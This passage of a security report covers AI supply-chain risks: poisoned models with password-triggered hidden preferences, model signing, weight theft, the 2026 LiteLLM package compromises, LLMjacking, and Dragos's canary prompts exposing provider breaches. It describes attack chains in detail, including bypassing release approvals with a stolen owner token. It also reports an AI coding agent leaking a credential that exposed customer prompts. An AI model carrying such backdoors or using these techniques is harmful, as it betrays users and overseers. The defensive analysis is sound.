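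Filtering the data cannot be the only defence. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning their poisoned data, including having another model rewrite every answer, and none reliably removed the preference. Questioning the trained model sometimes exposed the preference, but less often when the model showed it only after a password. Hu and colleagues considered it more promising to control what an agent may do. A harmful command still has to run, whatever triggers it, so a company can require approval for risky commands or run the agent where it can do little damage.

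### What a signature proves

A company that cannot detect a backdoor in a model's weights can still check where the weights came from. OpenSSF has published a standard for signing models, which NVIDIA uses for the models it releases. The publisher hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest with a private key. A user computes the hashes again and checks the signature with the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed even one weight since the signing, the hashes will not match the manifest. According to NVIDIA, the signature also covers the settings and other files, so it would reveal code added to them after signing.

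Signing protects well against an intruder who replaces a model in storage. With Microsoft's over-broad link, a user who checked a signature would have noticed a swapped file, unless the intruder also had Microsoft's signing key. Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever someone uploads it, deploys it or uses it to train another model.

The signature does not show that the model behaves well. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned text will sign the poisoned model, and the signature will be valid. Google's guarantee likewise holds only if nobody has compromised the machines used for training. A criminal can also sign a malicious model, since the standard accepts certificates that publishers issue to themselves. The user still has to decide whether to trust the name on the certificate.

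### Stealing the weights

A signature cannot stop anyone from copying a model file. A leading developer's weights are the product of very expensive training, and anyone who has a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of protection, based on which attackers each level is meant to stop.

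| Security level | Attackers the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional criminals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

The report also lists 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Weights can also leak without a break-in. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within weeks anyone could download a copy through file-sharing networks. Insiders belong in level 3 because they too already have access.

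Outsiders cannot easily find out which level a developer meets. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said this information was not public and gave only a personal estimate. Even a public claim would be hard to check at the top level, where detailed requirements are still at an early stage. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026, and its aim is a system that "could plausibly thwart" the most capable states.

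One defence against theft is to limit outgoing traffic, which slows the copying of large model files. A model with 500 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying it takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, over a connection of 1 gigabit per second. If the owner limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days.

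The limit need not interfere with an assistant that returns only text, since 10 megabits per second is enough for roughly 300,000 tokens each second at about four bytes per token. But slowing the theft helps only if somebody notices the transfer, and a thief could shorten it by storing each weight less precisely. At 4 bits per weight, the copy would take about 2.3 days, and the stolen model might work almost as well as the original.

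Small models benefit much less. If the appliance company's assistant had 8 billion weights of 16 bits, the file would be 16 gigabytes. Copying it out would take about two minutes at the higher speed and three and a half hours at the lower one. For such a company, limiting how many people and programs can access the file matters more.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to the secret methods behind a model, and finds 44 ways to attack them. A rival who learns a better training method may be able to build a similar model without stealing any weights. Limits on network traffic would not prevent this, because somebody can pass on such a method in a short conversation.

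### Copying a model through its answers

Model extraction does not require access to the file either, because it involves training an imitation on the model's answers. A million answers of 2,000 characters each take up about 2 gigabytes, one five-hundredth of the terabyte file, and would transfer in less than half an hour even at 10 megabits per second. They also leave through the channel that the developer built for customers, so a limit on outgoing traffic would not make them stand out.

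To detect someone copying a model by training another on its answers, the developer has to look for unusual patterns of use, such as one account asking hundreds of thousands of unrelated questions. This is difficult if the copier spreads the questions over many accounts, and an honest customer with a large project can look much the same. Limits on each account make copying harder but also inconvenience that customer. Copying yields less than stealing the model file, which gives the thief the whole model at once. The copier gets only what the answers reveal and must pay for both the answers and the training.

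A company that trains on the answers of a rival's model could also acquire biases that the rival's own engineers don't know about. Draganov and colleagues found that a hidden preference could pass from one developer's model to another's through answers that never mentioned it. For example, GPT-4.1 acquired a preference for the United Kingdom from answers written by Google's Gemma 3.

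## Compromised software packages: the LiteLLM attacks of 2026

Even a company with a sound model file has to run a lot of other people's software around the model. Suppose the appliance company wants its assistant to switch to a second inference provider whenever the first one is down. It could install LiteLLM, a free Python package that, according to its documentation, lets a program call more than 100 language models in one format. BerriAI, the company behind the package, also goes by LiteLLM. Twice in 2026, attackers published versions of the package that stole credentials.

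Developers can build LiteLLM into a program or run it as a gateway for a whole organisation. Keeping all the providers' API keys in the gateway's database makes it easier to control access and spending. But an intruder who takes over the gateway gets the keys to every model account it uses, as *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on a Korean PyTorch forum, points out.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

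Software projects usually publish through a build system, machines that automatically test the code, pack it into a release and upload it. Python packages go to a public registry, the Python Package Index (PyPI), where users install them from. Uploading requires a publishing credential, and anyone who steals it can release software under the project's name without changing the source code, where other developers might notice.

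In March 2026 LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Attackers had already broken into the Trivy project. Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials over several days rather than all at once. In a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*, Aqua said the attackers could have used a credential that still worked to copy the new ones.

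On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). They also changed 76 of the 77 tags on Trivy's add-on for GitHub's build service. A tag is a label, such as a version number, that points to one copy of the code and can usually be moved to another. Projects that asked for a familiar older version therefore ran the attackers' code. The attackers used the credentials this code collected from build systems to compromise more projects, including tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March. Security companies attribute the campaign to a criminal group called TeamPCP.

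The attackers reached LiteLLM on 24 March. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in their company's build system. All its steps shared one environment, which held permanent publishing credentials, and nobody had pinned the version of Trivy it used. JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* adds that the system installed the newest Trivy on every run without checking the file against a known hash. The compromised Trivy scanner could therefore read a publishing credential it did not need.

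Dholakia and Jaff present this as their current understanding. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* confirmed that the attackers had published outside the normal release process, but did not confirm exactly how they obtained the credential. PyPI's report, as the Korean post summarises it, also traces the stolen credential to Trivy, so the company's explanation is probably right.

At 10:39 UTC the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, and version 1.82.8 followed soon after. The malicious code in 1.82.7 was in the package's gateway and ran only when a program used the gateway. Version 1.82.8 also ran it whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM. The code collected cloud credentials, database passwords and cryptographic keys, encrypted them and sent them to a web address resembling LiteLLM's. It also installed a program that fetched further instructions,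 and on a Kubernetes cluster it tried to take over the other machines.

A mistake in the malware led to its discovery. It kept starting new copies of itself on the computer of Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, until the machine crashed. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public report of the problem with automated comments and used a maintainer's account to close it.

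### How long and how many

Sources differ on how long the packages were available before PyPI quarantined them. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Update*, give about 40 minutes. Sonatype's *Compromised litellm PyPI Package Delivers Multi-Stage Credential Stealer* (2026) gives at least two hours, and Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives about three. Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38, 2 hours and 59 minutes after the first upload.

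The 40-minute figure is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. It would put the quarantine at about 11:19, half an hour before the time Integrity360 gives for McMahon's discovery, yet Help Net Security reports that McMahon was the first to raise the alarm. Whichever figure is right, LiteLLM sensibly advised users to check anything they had installed up to 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted the packages.

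Snyk puts LiteLLM's normal traffic at 3.4 million downloads a day, which is about 94,000 in 40 minutes or 425,000 in three hours. These figures include every version of the package, so the number of malicious copies downloaded must have been lower. The number of affected organisations must have been lower still, since one build system may download the same package many times a day.

The title of The CyberSec Guru's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* refers to credentials exposed at "thousands of organizations". A credential was exposed if the attackers' code could have reached it, even if they never received or used it. Mercor, which recruits specialists to help train AI models, reported a breach and linked it to the March attack. It said it was one of thousands of companies affected, but it had no way to count the others.

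### Why users of the Docker image escaped

Many organisations run the LiteLLM gateway from its official Docker container image. According to Dholakia and Jaff, these users were safe in March because the image pinned its dependencies. That is, it specified an exact version of each package it needed to run, so it did not pick up the new releases from PyPI. People who built their own images during the attack and let the installer choose the newest LiteLLM were exposed.

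Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes the same pattern in the company's own code. Projects with a lock file, which records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, had stayed on a safe version of LiteLLM. Projects that required LiteLLM without specifying a version, or specified version 1.79.2 "or later", were vulnerable because the latest version during the attack was malicious.

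Pinning to a version number is safe only if nobody can change the code it refers to. The Trivy attackers moved tags that many projects had treated as fixed. Comet notes that a GitHub feature that makes releases unchangeable protected the one surviving tag. Pinning to a hash avoids this problem because different code has a different hash.

However, a pinned package does not receive security fixes until someone changes the pin. In *August Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaffer reported 79 security fixes in a single month. LiteLLM supplies fixes only for its last four minor versions, and it announced in April that it would release a new minor version every week. A company that pins LiteLLM therefore has to review the pin about once a month.

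After March, LiteLLM also planned a cooldown for the packages in its own build system, which means waiting before adopting a new version so that others have time to find problems. PyPI removed both bad March versions on the day they appeared, so a one-day cooldown would have protected LiteLLM's users. A cooldown works only if somebody else installs or scans the new version first and reports what they find.

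### The second compromise

On 21 October 2026 attackers published another malicious version, 1.107.0. This time LiteLLM's own build system built, signed and released it. Jensen and Wang (2026), who both work for the company, describe how this happened in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* and correct several of the company's statements from the first two days.

It began on 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental platform the company used to run AI agents. Staff soon noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. Removing the file did not protect against anyone who had already copied the key.

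The agents on this platform proposed code changes on GitHub, so the platform held a GitHub access token. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organisation, although one limited to proposing changes would have been enough. On 10 October an attacker logged in with the leaked master key and took the token, which gave control of every repository. GitHub normally requires owners to confirm their identity again before sensitive actions, but not when a program uses such a token.

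The attacker then ran jobs on the build system to collect more credentials, and obtained two engineers' tokens. The attacker searched LiteLLM's other internal systems mainly for API keys to inference services.

The malicious release was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20 because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who had access to that registry. As in version 1.82.8, the malware ran whenever Python started. According to an analysis by the security company SafeDep, reported in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026), the malware also took saved browser passwords, credentials for AI coding tools and the provider keys in the gateway's database.

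*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites Wiz's count of about 49,000 compromised downloads. At LiteLLM's March download rate, users would have downloaded about 245,000 copies across all versions in those 104 minutes. On that assumption, four out of five downloads were of older versions, which suggests that version pinning protected many users.

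Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. By 26 October no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach. Australian police have charged two men they allege are members of TeamPCP, but Martin describes the October attacker as unidentified.

### What the new defences did

After March, LiteLLM separated the stages of its build system and began pinning its build tools. The October attacker did not use a compromised tool to get in, so the attack hardly tested these measures. Separation limits what a compromised package can read but does little against someone with an owner's token, who can start a job in any stage.

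LiteLLM had also announced a move to Trusted Publishing, in which PyPI gives an approved build process a short-lived credential, so there is no permanent one to steal. This blocks the method used in March, when the attackers uploaded files directly. In October the attacker had to take over the official release process instead.

The approval rules for that process at first stopped the attacker, who tried to make LiteLLM's release repository fetch its code from a malicious repository but could not get the change approved. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the restriction off. Until earlier that week, a release had also needed approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule to publish more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

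Jensen and Wang point out that the owner's token could have removed the device rule as well. They believe the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious log entries. The device rule would therefore not have stopped the attack, but the attacker would have had to make another conspicuous change, which someone might have noticed before users installed the result.

LiteLLM had signed its Docker images since version 1.83.0, the first release after the March attack, so that users could check where they came from. The signatures gave no protection in October because the images came from LiteLLM's build system and were validly signed. A signature could have helped in March, when the attackers bypassed the build system. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing tool, warns about this kind of mismatch between a project's source code and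 its published package.

This time the official Docker image was also compromised. Its dependencies may still have been pinned, but the image itself was malicious, and LiteLLM's registries offered it under tags such as "latest" and "main-stable". Users who had pinned an earlier image were not affected, nor were enterprise customers with a private registry.

LiteLLM decided to replace every credential for its internal systems and suppliers, and changed its signing key on 23 October. LiteLLM says it has signed releases without a stored key since 15 November. This prevents attackers from stealing a signing key, but it would not stop another attacker who controls the build system. Cancelling the leaked key in May would have been the simplest and most useful precaution. Aqua had caused similar trouble in March by not replacing all of its credentials.

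### Bills of materials

A company can have LiteLLM installed without having chosen it, because agent frameworks and other AI tools may install it as a dependency. In March, Dholakia and Jaff published volunteers' scripts that searched an organisation's build logs for the two compromised versions. A software bill of materials (SBOM) makes this search much easier because it lists every component of a program with its version, including those installed by other components.

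In May, attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, one of which belonged to the model developer Mistral. LiteLLM's developers could tell users clearly that the software did not contain Mistral's package, because it contacts Mistral's service directly.

An SBOM shows which components are present, but not whether they are safe. On 21 October, version 1.107.0 would have looked like any other official release. An SBOM for LiteLLM would not normally have listed Trivy, because Trivy ran on the build machines and was not part of the finished package. To cover this risk, a company also needs an inventory of its build tools.

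An AI bill of materials adds the models and datasets a system uses and where they came from. The appliance company's would include the public model the company started with and the support conversations it used for training. This would be valuable if someone found a backdoor in the public model, but of little help after a credential theft, because bills of materials do not usually list the credentials a malicious process could have reached. Datadog advises affected companies to list all of those credentials and replace them, starting with those that can publish code or create infrastructure.

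### What AI changed

Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* (2026) treats the March attack as an old kind of supply chain attack, not a new one specific to AI. The rest of the campaign supports this view. None of the attacks required knowledge of how a language model works, and the attackers' earlier targets included JavaScript packages unrelated to AI. Three days after LiteLLM, the same attackers compromised Telnyx, a package for telephone services.

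Targeting AI software changed what the attackers could gain. A telephone package may run beside a few valuable credentials, but a LiteLLM gateway is designed to keep them in one place. Datadog's description of the March malware doesn't mention a search specifically for model keys, though the malware would have found any in a program's settings. The October malware took model keys directly from the gateway's database. Thieves can use these keys for LLMjacking.

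LiteLLM's rapid development was also a factor. In the month with 79 security fixes, its developers made 375 other bug fixes and 142 feature changes. Providers keep releasing new models, and users expect the gateway to support them immediately. Frequent releases encourage users to install the newest version automatically, and in October LiteLLM weakened its approval rule so that it could publish more often. The company also added risk by giving its agent platform, an experimental tool for AI agents, far more power over its code than the agents needed.

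AI may also shorten the time users have to install a fix. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) argue in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that attackers can use AI agents to work out from a public patch how to exploit the flaw it repairs. LiteLLM therefore now sends fixes for its most severe flaws to a private registry first and publishes them later. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) offers some support for their argument. Wiz's researchers used the coding agent Claude Code to examine LiteLLM's source code and found a way past one of its logins, as well as another flaw that let a logged-in user take full control of the server. They had no patch to point them to these flaws, which should make finding them harder.

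Private fixes protect the organisations that receive them, but everyone else unknowingly runs the flawed version for longer. AI-assisted attacks also make a cooldown riskier. Waiting a few days protects a company from a malicious release like 1.107.0, but it also gives attackers time to exploit any serious flaw that a release fixes. A company can limit both risks by applying the cooldown to routine updates and installing urgent security fixes as soon as it has tested them. It still has to trust the project to identify security fixes correctly, and in October the attacker could have published a false security notice from LiteLLM's own GitHub account.

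## Stolen keys and breaches at companies that host models

The attacker who compromised LiteLLM in October 2026 soon tested stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals can sell that kind of access. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking*, published on 2 November 2026, describes the trade that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, saw that year. A key can leak from the company that uses it or from any supplier that holds a copy, such as an inference provider. Suppliers also hold customers' prompts, which often contain more keys.

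### How thieves obtain and resell access

LLMjacking bypasses the victim's chatbot. According to *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026), the thieves usually start with an API key for a language model or a stolen or exposed credential for a cloud account, such as the token that keeps an employee signed in. They use it to look for more credentials and widen their permissions. Some also exploit flaws in routing gateways of the kind LiteLLM provides.

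In the running example, attackers who stole the API key from the support assistant's settings would need no malware and no further access to the company's machines.

Google has started to see some groups break in and then pass the access to others, who run what Google calls "LLM Mixers". A mixer is a gateway that pools access from many victims and resells it to criminal customers. The customers send their requests to one address, as they would with a legitimate router, and if one victim cancels a key, the mixer can switch to another victim's. Because the victims pay for the computing, the seller can charge less than legitimate providers and still make a profit.

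The requests also go out in the victim's name. If a buyer uses the appliance company's key to write scam messages, the appliance company appears to be breaking the provider's rules, and the provider may suspend its account. A company that does not log its prompts will struggle to show that somebody else sent the requests.

Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off access. The victims were in finance, retail, technology and transport, in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. These are the most expensive cases, and a small company with a low usage limit from its provider would lose far less.

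### Why it costs more than mining

Criminals who break into cloud accounts have long used them to mine cryptocurrency, a practice called cryptojacking. The ShadowRay intruders did this on a cluster that would have cost over $3 million a year to rent, or about $8,200 a day. They took roughly 60% of its processing power, worth about $4,900 a day. The worst daily bill in Mandiant's cases was at least 20 times as high.

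Part of the difference is who supplies the hardware. A miner on a hijacked cluster can use only the machines in that cluster, which the owner may be paying for anyway. Someone with a stolen model key can use the provider's machines, up to the account's rate limit, and serve many buyers at once, with each request adding to the account holder's bill.

The thieves' incentives also differ. A miner earns a little each day and benefits from going unnoticed for months, as the ShadowRay intruders tried to do. A stolen model key may stop working as soon as its owner looks at the bill, so the thief has reason to use it as fast as possible. Mandiant contrasts the gradual drain of cryptojacking with LLMjacking charges that spike within hours. Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking from now on.

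A sudden spike is easier to notice than a slow drain, and a spending limit can stop it automatically. Suppose the appliance company's assistant normally costs $200 a day and the company sets a limit of $600. A thief spending $100,000 a day, or about $70 a minute, would reach the limit in less than nine minutes, and the provider would then refuse further requests.

Once a spending limit is reached, it also blocks real customers' requests, so a stolen key can cause an outage, and a thief who only wants to disrupt the company can cause one on purpose. For most companies the limit is still worthwhile, because an outage of the support chat costs less than a six-figure bill. The company can reduce the disruption by giving each application its own key and limit, so that a key stolen from a test project does not shut down the assistant. A warning at, say, $300 also helps by leaving time to replace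 the key before the limit is reached.

The spending limit must use current figures. If a provider adds up charges six hours late, the thief could spend about $25,000 before the limit takes effect. A budget that only sends an email is weaker still, because someone has to read it, possibly on a Saturday night.

### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

A break-in at an inference provider can expose many companies' credentials at once. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026.

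Greig (2026) quotes the company's notices in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October and hired Unit 42, the investigation team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The investigators attributed the breach to a well-known criminal group that works for money. The group stole account information, billing information and secrets (credentials that let people or programs use a system). Fireworks said this affected a "limited number of customer accounts" and that it had notified all of them. That phrase is not very informative, since even 1% of Fireworks' customers would be a hundred businesses.

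The second breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they reached the machines through that provider and ran their own program. They got access to internal data, invoices, payment histories, datasets and other AI-related data. The intrusion came through a supplier rather than Fireworks' main service, but the development machines still gave access to customers' data.

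Fireworks described its breaches as part of the string of attacks covered in Google's report on LLMjacking. The connection is plausible because the first group took the kind of credentials that LLMjackers want, but the theft doesn't establish that anyone used keys from Fireworks to run models.

One of the customers was Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. Fireworks ran openly available models for Notion's AI features and sorted conversations into categories for Insights, a feature that helps Notion's customers understand how they use AI. Insights displays only totals, but a program has to read the conversations to produce a chart of popular topics, so Notion still had to send text to another company.

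Notion learned of the incident on 2 November, nine days after the intruders reached the development machines. That day it disconnected its systems from Fireworks and deleted its data there. On 6 November Fireworks told Notion that the intruders might have accessed customer data, and Notion switched off Insights while it investigated. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the second breach exposed some Notion AI chats. Deleting the data was sensible, but it could not affect copies the intruders had already made.

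The exposure of those chats involved at least four parties: the person who typed them, Notion, Fireworks and the cloud provider. The person had an agreement only with Notion, and Notion had no control over the machines where the intrusion began. The intrusion also harmed Uber drivers, who had even less reason to know which company processed data about them.

Suppliers that don't run models can also hold valuable keys. Braintrust, which makes tools for testing AI applications, had a similar exposure of its customers' model keys in May 2026. A testing tool has to call the models it tests, and it uses the customer's keys to do so, which means the calls are charged to the customer's account.

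### Planting secrets in prompts

Fireworks noticed its intruders, but if a provider misses a breach, it cannot warn anyone, and its customers cannot inspect its machines themselves. The industrial security company Dragos looked for a way to detect such thefts from outside. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, created Metasploit, a widely used tool for testing computer defences.

From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained decoys called canaries. *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) lists web links, passwords for remote login, references to private code repositories, and Amazon access keys among the decoys. The Amazon keys worked but belonged to empty accounts. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* adds that these accounts had full logging,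 so Dragos could see what anyone did with a key.

Dragos put each secret in only one prompt, sent to one provider. If someone later tried the secret, Dragos could identify the prompt, along with the model, router and privacy setting used.

This works because nobody could realistically have guessed the secret. The secret part of an Amazon key has 40 characters, each with 64 possible values, so there are 64^40, or 2^240, possible secrets. Even if Dragos had planted two million keys (about 2^21) and an attacker had made a trillion guesses (about 2^40), the chance of hitting any of them would have been about 2^61 / 2^240, or 1 in 2^179 (roughly 1 in 10^54). Whoever used the key must have obtained it from the prompt or a copy of it.

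Tracing a leaked secret to a prompt does not by itself reveal who leaked it. Suppose a prompt passes through a router to provider A, and someone later uses the key it contained. The leak could be at the router, at A, at a company to which A forwards requests, or at Dragos. Comparing routes narrows this down. If keys sent directly to A also leak, while keys sent through the same router to provider B do not, the likely source is A or a company to which it forwards requests. A leak at Dragos would tend to expose keys sent to many unrelated providers.

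Dragos therefore also had to find out where its prompts went. It put a link to an image on its own server in each request, so any system that fetched the image revealed its address and the time. It also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wrapped the next router's error message in its own, so the reply exposed the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and KBY Technologies reports that several hundred of them included an unidentified system. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) instead reports several hundred unidentified systems, which may not be the same count because one system can be part of many routes.

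### Three breaches that the providers had missed

Dragos found thieves using secrets from prompts it had sent to three inference providers. The earliest breach dated to mid-July, and none of the providers knew it had been breached until Dragos told them.

In the largest case, Dragos had sent one provider a couple of hundred Amazon keys, each in a separate request, during a few short periods in late October. The thieves took every one of those requests, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos concludes that the intruders copied traffic where it entered the provider's systems, not at the servers that run the models. This fits the evidence well, because a rejected request would never have reached a model server. However, KBY Technologies rightly calls it an interpretation, since no provider has confirmed the cause.

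The provider was handling real customers' requests at the same time, and Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied those too, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). If the attackers had copied each request with probability f, the chance that they took every one of 200 planted requests would be f^200, which is about 1 in 29,000 for f = 0.95 and only 13% for f = 0.99. So they were copying nearly everything, assuming that they could not tell planted requests from real ones and that Dragos did not choose the periods afterwards to match the thefts.

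The thieves tested some of the keys within hours. They then listed the accounts' storage and searched for more passwords. They also tried to switch on language models in Bedrock, Amazon's service for running them, and to create new model keys and users. They sent Amazon tens of thousands of requests with the stolen keys. These actions closely match the first steps of LLMjacking as Google describes it, and suggest that thieves now also look for keys in prompts.

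One attacker seems to have had access to two of the providers, because a single rented server used secrets from both at almost the same time. On 1 November the attacker also began using ARTEX, a penetration-testing framework that relies on a language model, but only to check that keys they already had still worked.

There were at least three such breaches, but that count doesn't measure how common they are, because Dragos detects a theft only if the thief tries to use a secret. Someone who steals prompts for the business plans in them may never try a password, and a careful thief may recognise an empty Amazon account as a decoy. Intruders may also wait before using the secrets, so a provider whose secrets are unused may still have been breached.

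### Resellers who read the prompts

Other prompts leaked without any break-in. On an AI inference marketplace that Dragos does not name, anyone can offer to run a model, and the router sends each request to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers set very low prices and logged the requests they received.

Those Dragos traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried to log in with them by hand, then tried several Amazon keys from the same machine. One of these keys had gone through a different router, whose operator was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace. The router's customers had no way to know that their prompts were going there. The operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

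Dragos also found a seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. The model therefore receives text that the customer did not write, which makes this a problem of integrity as well as confidentiality.

A low-price inference provider may do more with the data it receives than run models on it. If the appliance company chose its provider by price alone, it might get correct answers for months while the provider also read customers' names and addresses, and testing the quality of the answers would not reveal this.

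### What zero data retention covers

Dragos found requests with a setting called zero data retention (ZDR) among those stolen from two of the three breached providers. Under this setting, a provider does not routinely store prompts and replies after processing a request, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community.

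The thefts do not prove that those two providers broke their promise. A provider has to hold a prompt in readable form while the model works on it, and an intruder who is already inside can copy it in those seconds, even if the provider deletes its own copy immediately afterwards. Alternatively, the provider may have stored the prompt despite the setting, and the intruder found it later. The stolen secret would look the same in both cases, so an investigator would need to know when the intruder got in. A prompt sent before that date could only have come from storage.

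A breach at the inference provider NEAR AI illustrates the first possibility. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes how an intruder used a flaw in the inference software SGLang to run code on one of its servers. From there the intruder reached other systems and downloaded account details of about 100 users of Private Chat, an older chat service, as well as chat histories and settings from 18 older AI agents. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened conversations or files stored in Private Chat. On 8 November the intruder could also have watched requests as the server processed them, whether or not they were stored. These included requests in "confidential mode", which relies on the confidential computing described earlier.

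ZDR does limit how much past data an intruder can collect. If a provider stores no conversations, an intruder has to wait for new ones instead of taking a year's worth in an afternoon. This protection helps less the longer the intruder goes unnoticed, and the earliest of the three breaches began about four months before Dragos published its results.

The setting also binds only companies that have agreed to it. A request through a router may pass through several companies, and if one of them forwards the request to an undisclosed reseller, the first company's promise does little good.

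### The links that a Chinese laboratory opened

Dragos's clearest evidence of ignored privacy settings came from a Chinese AI laboratory that Moore's post does not name. Between July and October, the laboratory's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, and from about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or ZDR. The settings evidently did not prevent the fetching. The higher share does not mean that they increased it, since the marked requests may have gone to different models or by different routes.

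Prompts sent to American companies that offer the laboratory's models led to the same visits. A program in another cloud later tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only when the prompts had gone to this laboratory's models.

*MiniMax data exposure warning* (The News International, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Dragos identified the Chinese company MiniMax as having exposed confidential data even from users who had opted out of storage. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many inference providers, had already emailed its users about MiniMax. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that the email warned that third parties might have read prompts and outputs, and advised users to replace their keys. Someone had opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after the requests.

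MiniMax published its explanation on 24 November. It said a security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and automatically visited some of them. It acknowledged that this included zero data retention (ZDR) requests. MiniMax has since switched the system off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the links from its logs. It found no sign in the requests it checked that anyone had disclosed prompts or replies to third parties, apart from the visits to the links.

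This is a reasonable explanation for a fetched link. Security software often visits links to check whether they are harmful, and no person has to read the prompt. A delay of two to five days is odd for a system meant to catch harmful links, but it could occur if the system processes its logs in batches. Even if this explanation is right, MiniMax still broke its ZDR promise by keeping part of the prompt. A private link can be as sensitive as a password if anyone who has it can open the document.

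Another of Dragos's observations needs more care than it has received. Twenty-four days after one prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it must have obtained the rest elsewhere. The Hacker News and KBY Technologies both repeat Dragos's conclusion that this person was reading a stored copy of the full prompt.

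The evidence shows that somebody kept the link for 24 days, but not that they kept the prompt around it. A log that contained only links, like the one MiniMax describes, would also have held the complete link. The timing would fit if employees had received the eight characters from Dragos, searched their logs for a match and shared it with colleagues.

### What else could set off a canary

The secrets differ in how strongly their use indicates theft. A visit to a secret link is the weakest evidence, because many innocent programs follow links. One large American provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after Dragos had sent a single request to its search service. A search service would be expected to open a link when asked about it. The later visits show that the provider stored the link, but they hardly suggest theft.

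An attempt to use an Amazon key is stronger evidence, but it can still be harmless. Some security tools search text for leaked keys and automatically check whether each one still works so that they can warn the owner. Warning the owner doesn't require creating new users in the account or switching on language models there. The thieves' actions after testing the keys are therefore better evidence of a crime than the test itself. Dragos could record those actions because it used working keys with full logging instead of random strings.

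A secret can also leak from somewhere other than the live service. Together AI, another inference provider, disclosed such a case in *Security event*, which covers prompts from June and July 2026. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes how it happened. Together had collected samples of customers' prompts for testing and kept them in a private repository on Hugging Face. An AI coding agent working on one of the company's public projects then published a credential for that repository along with its code. Someone used the credential to download the samples, which included five decoys that security researchers had planted.

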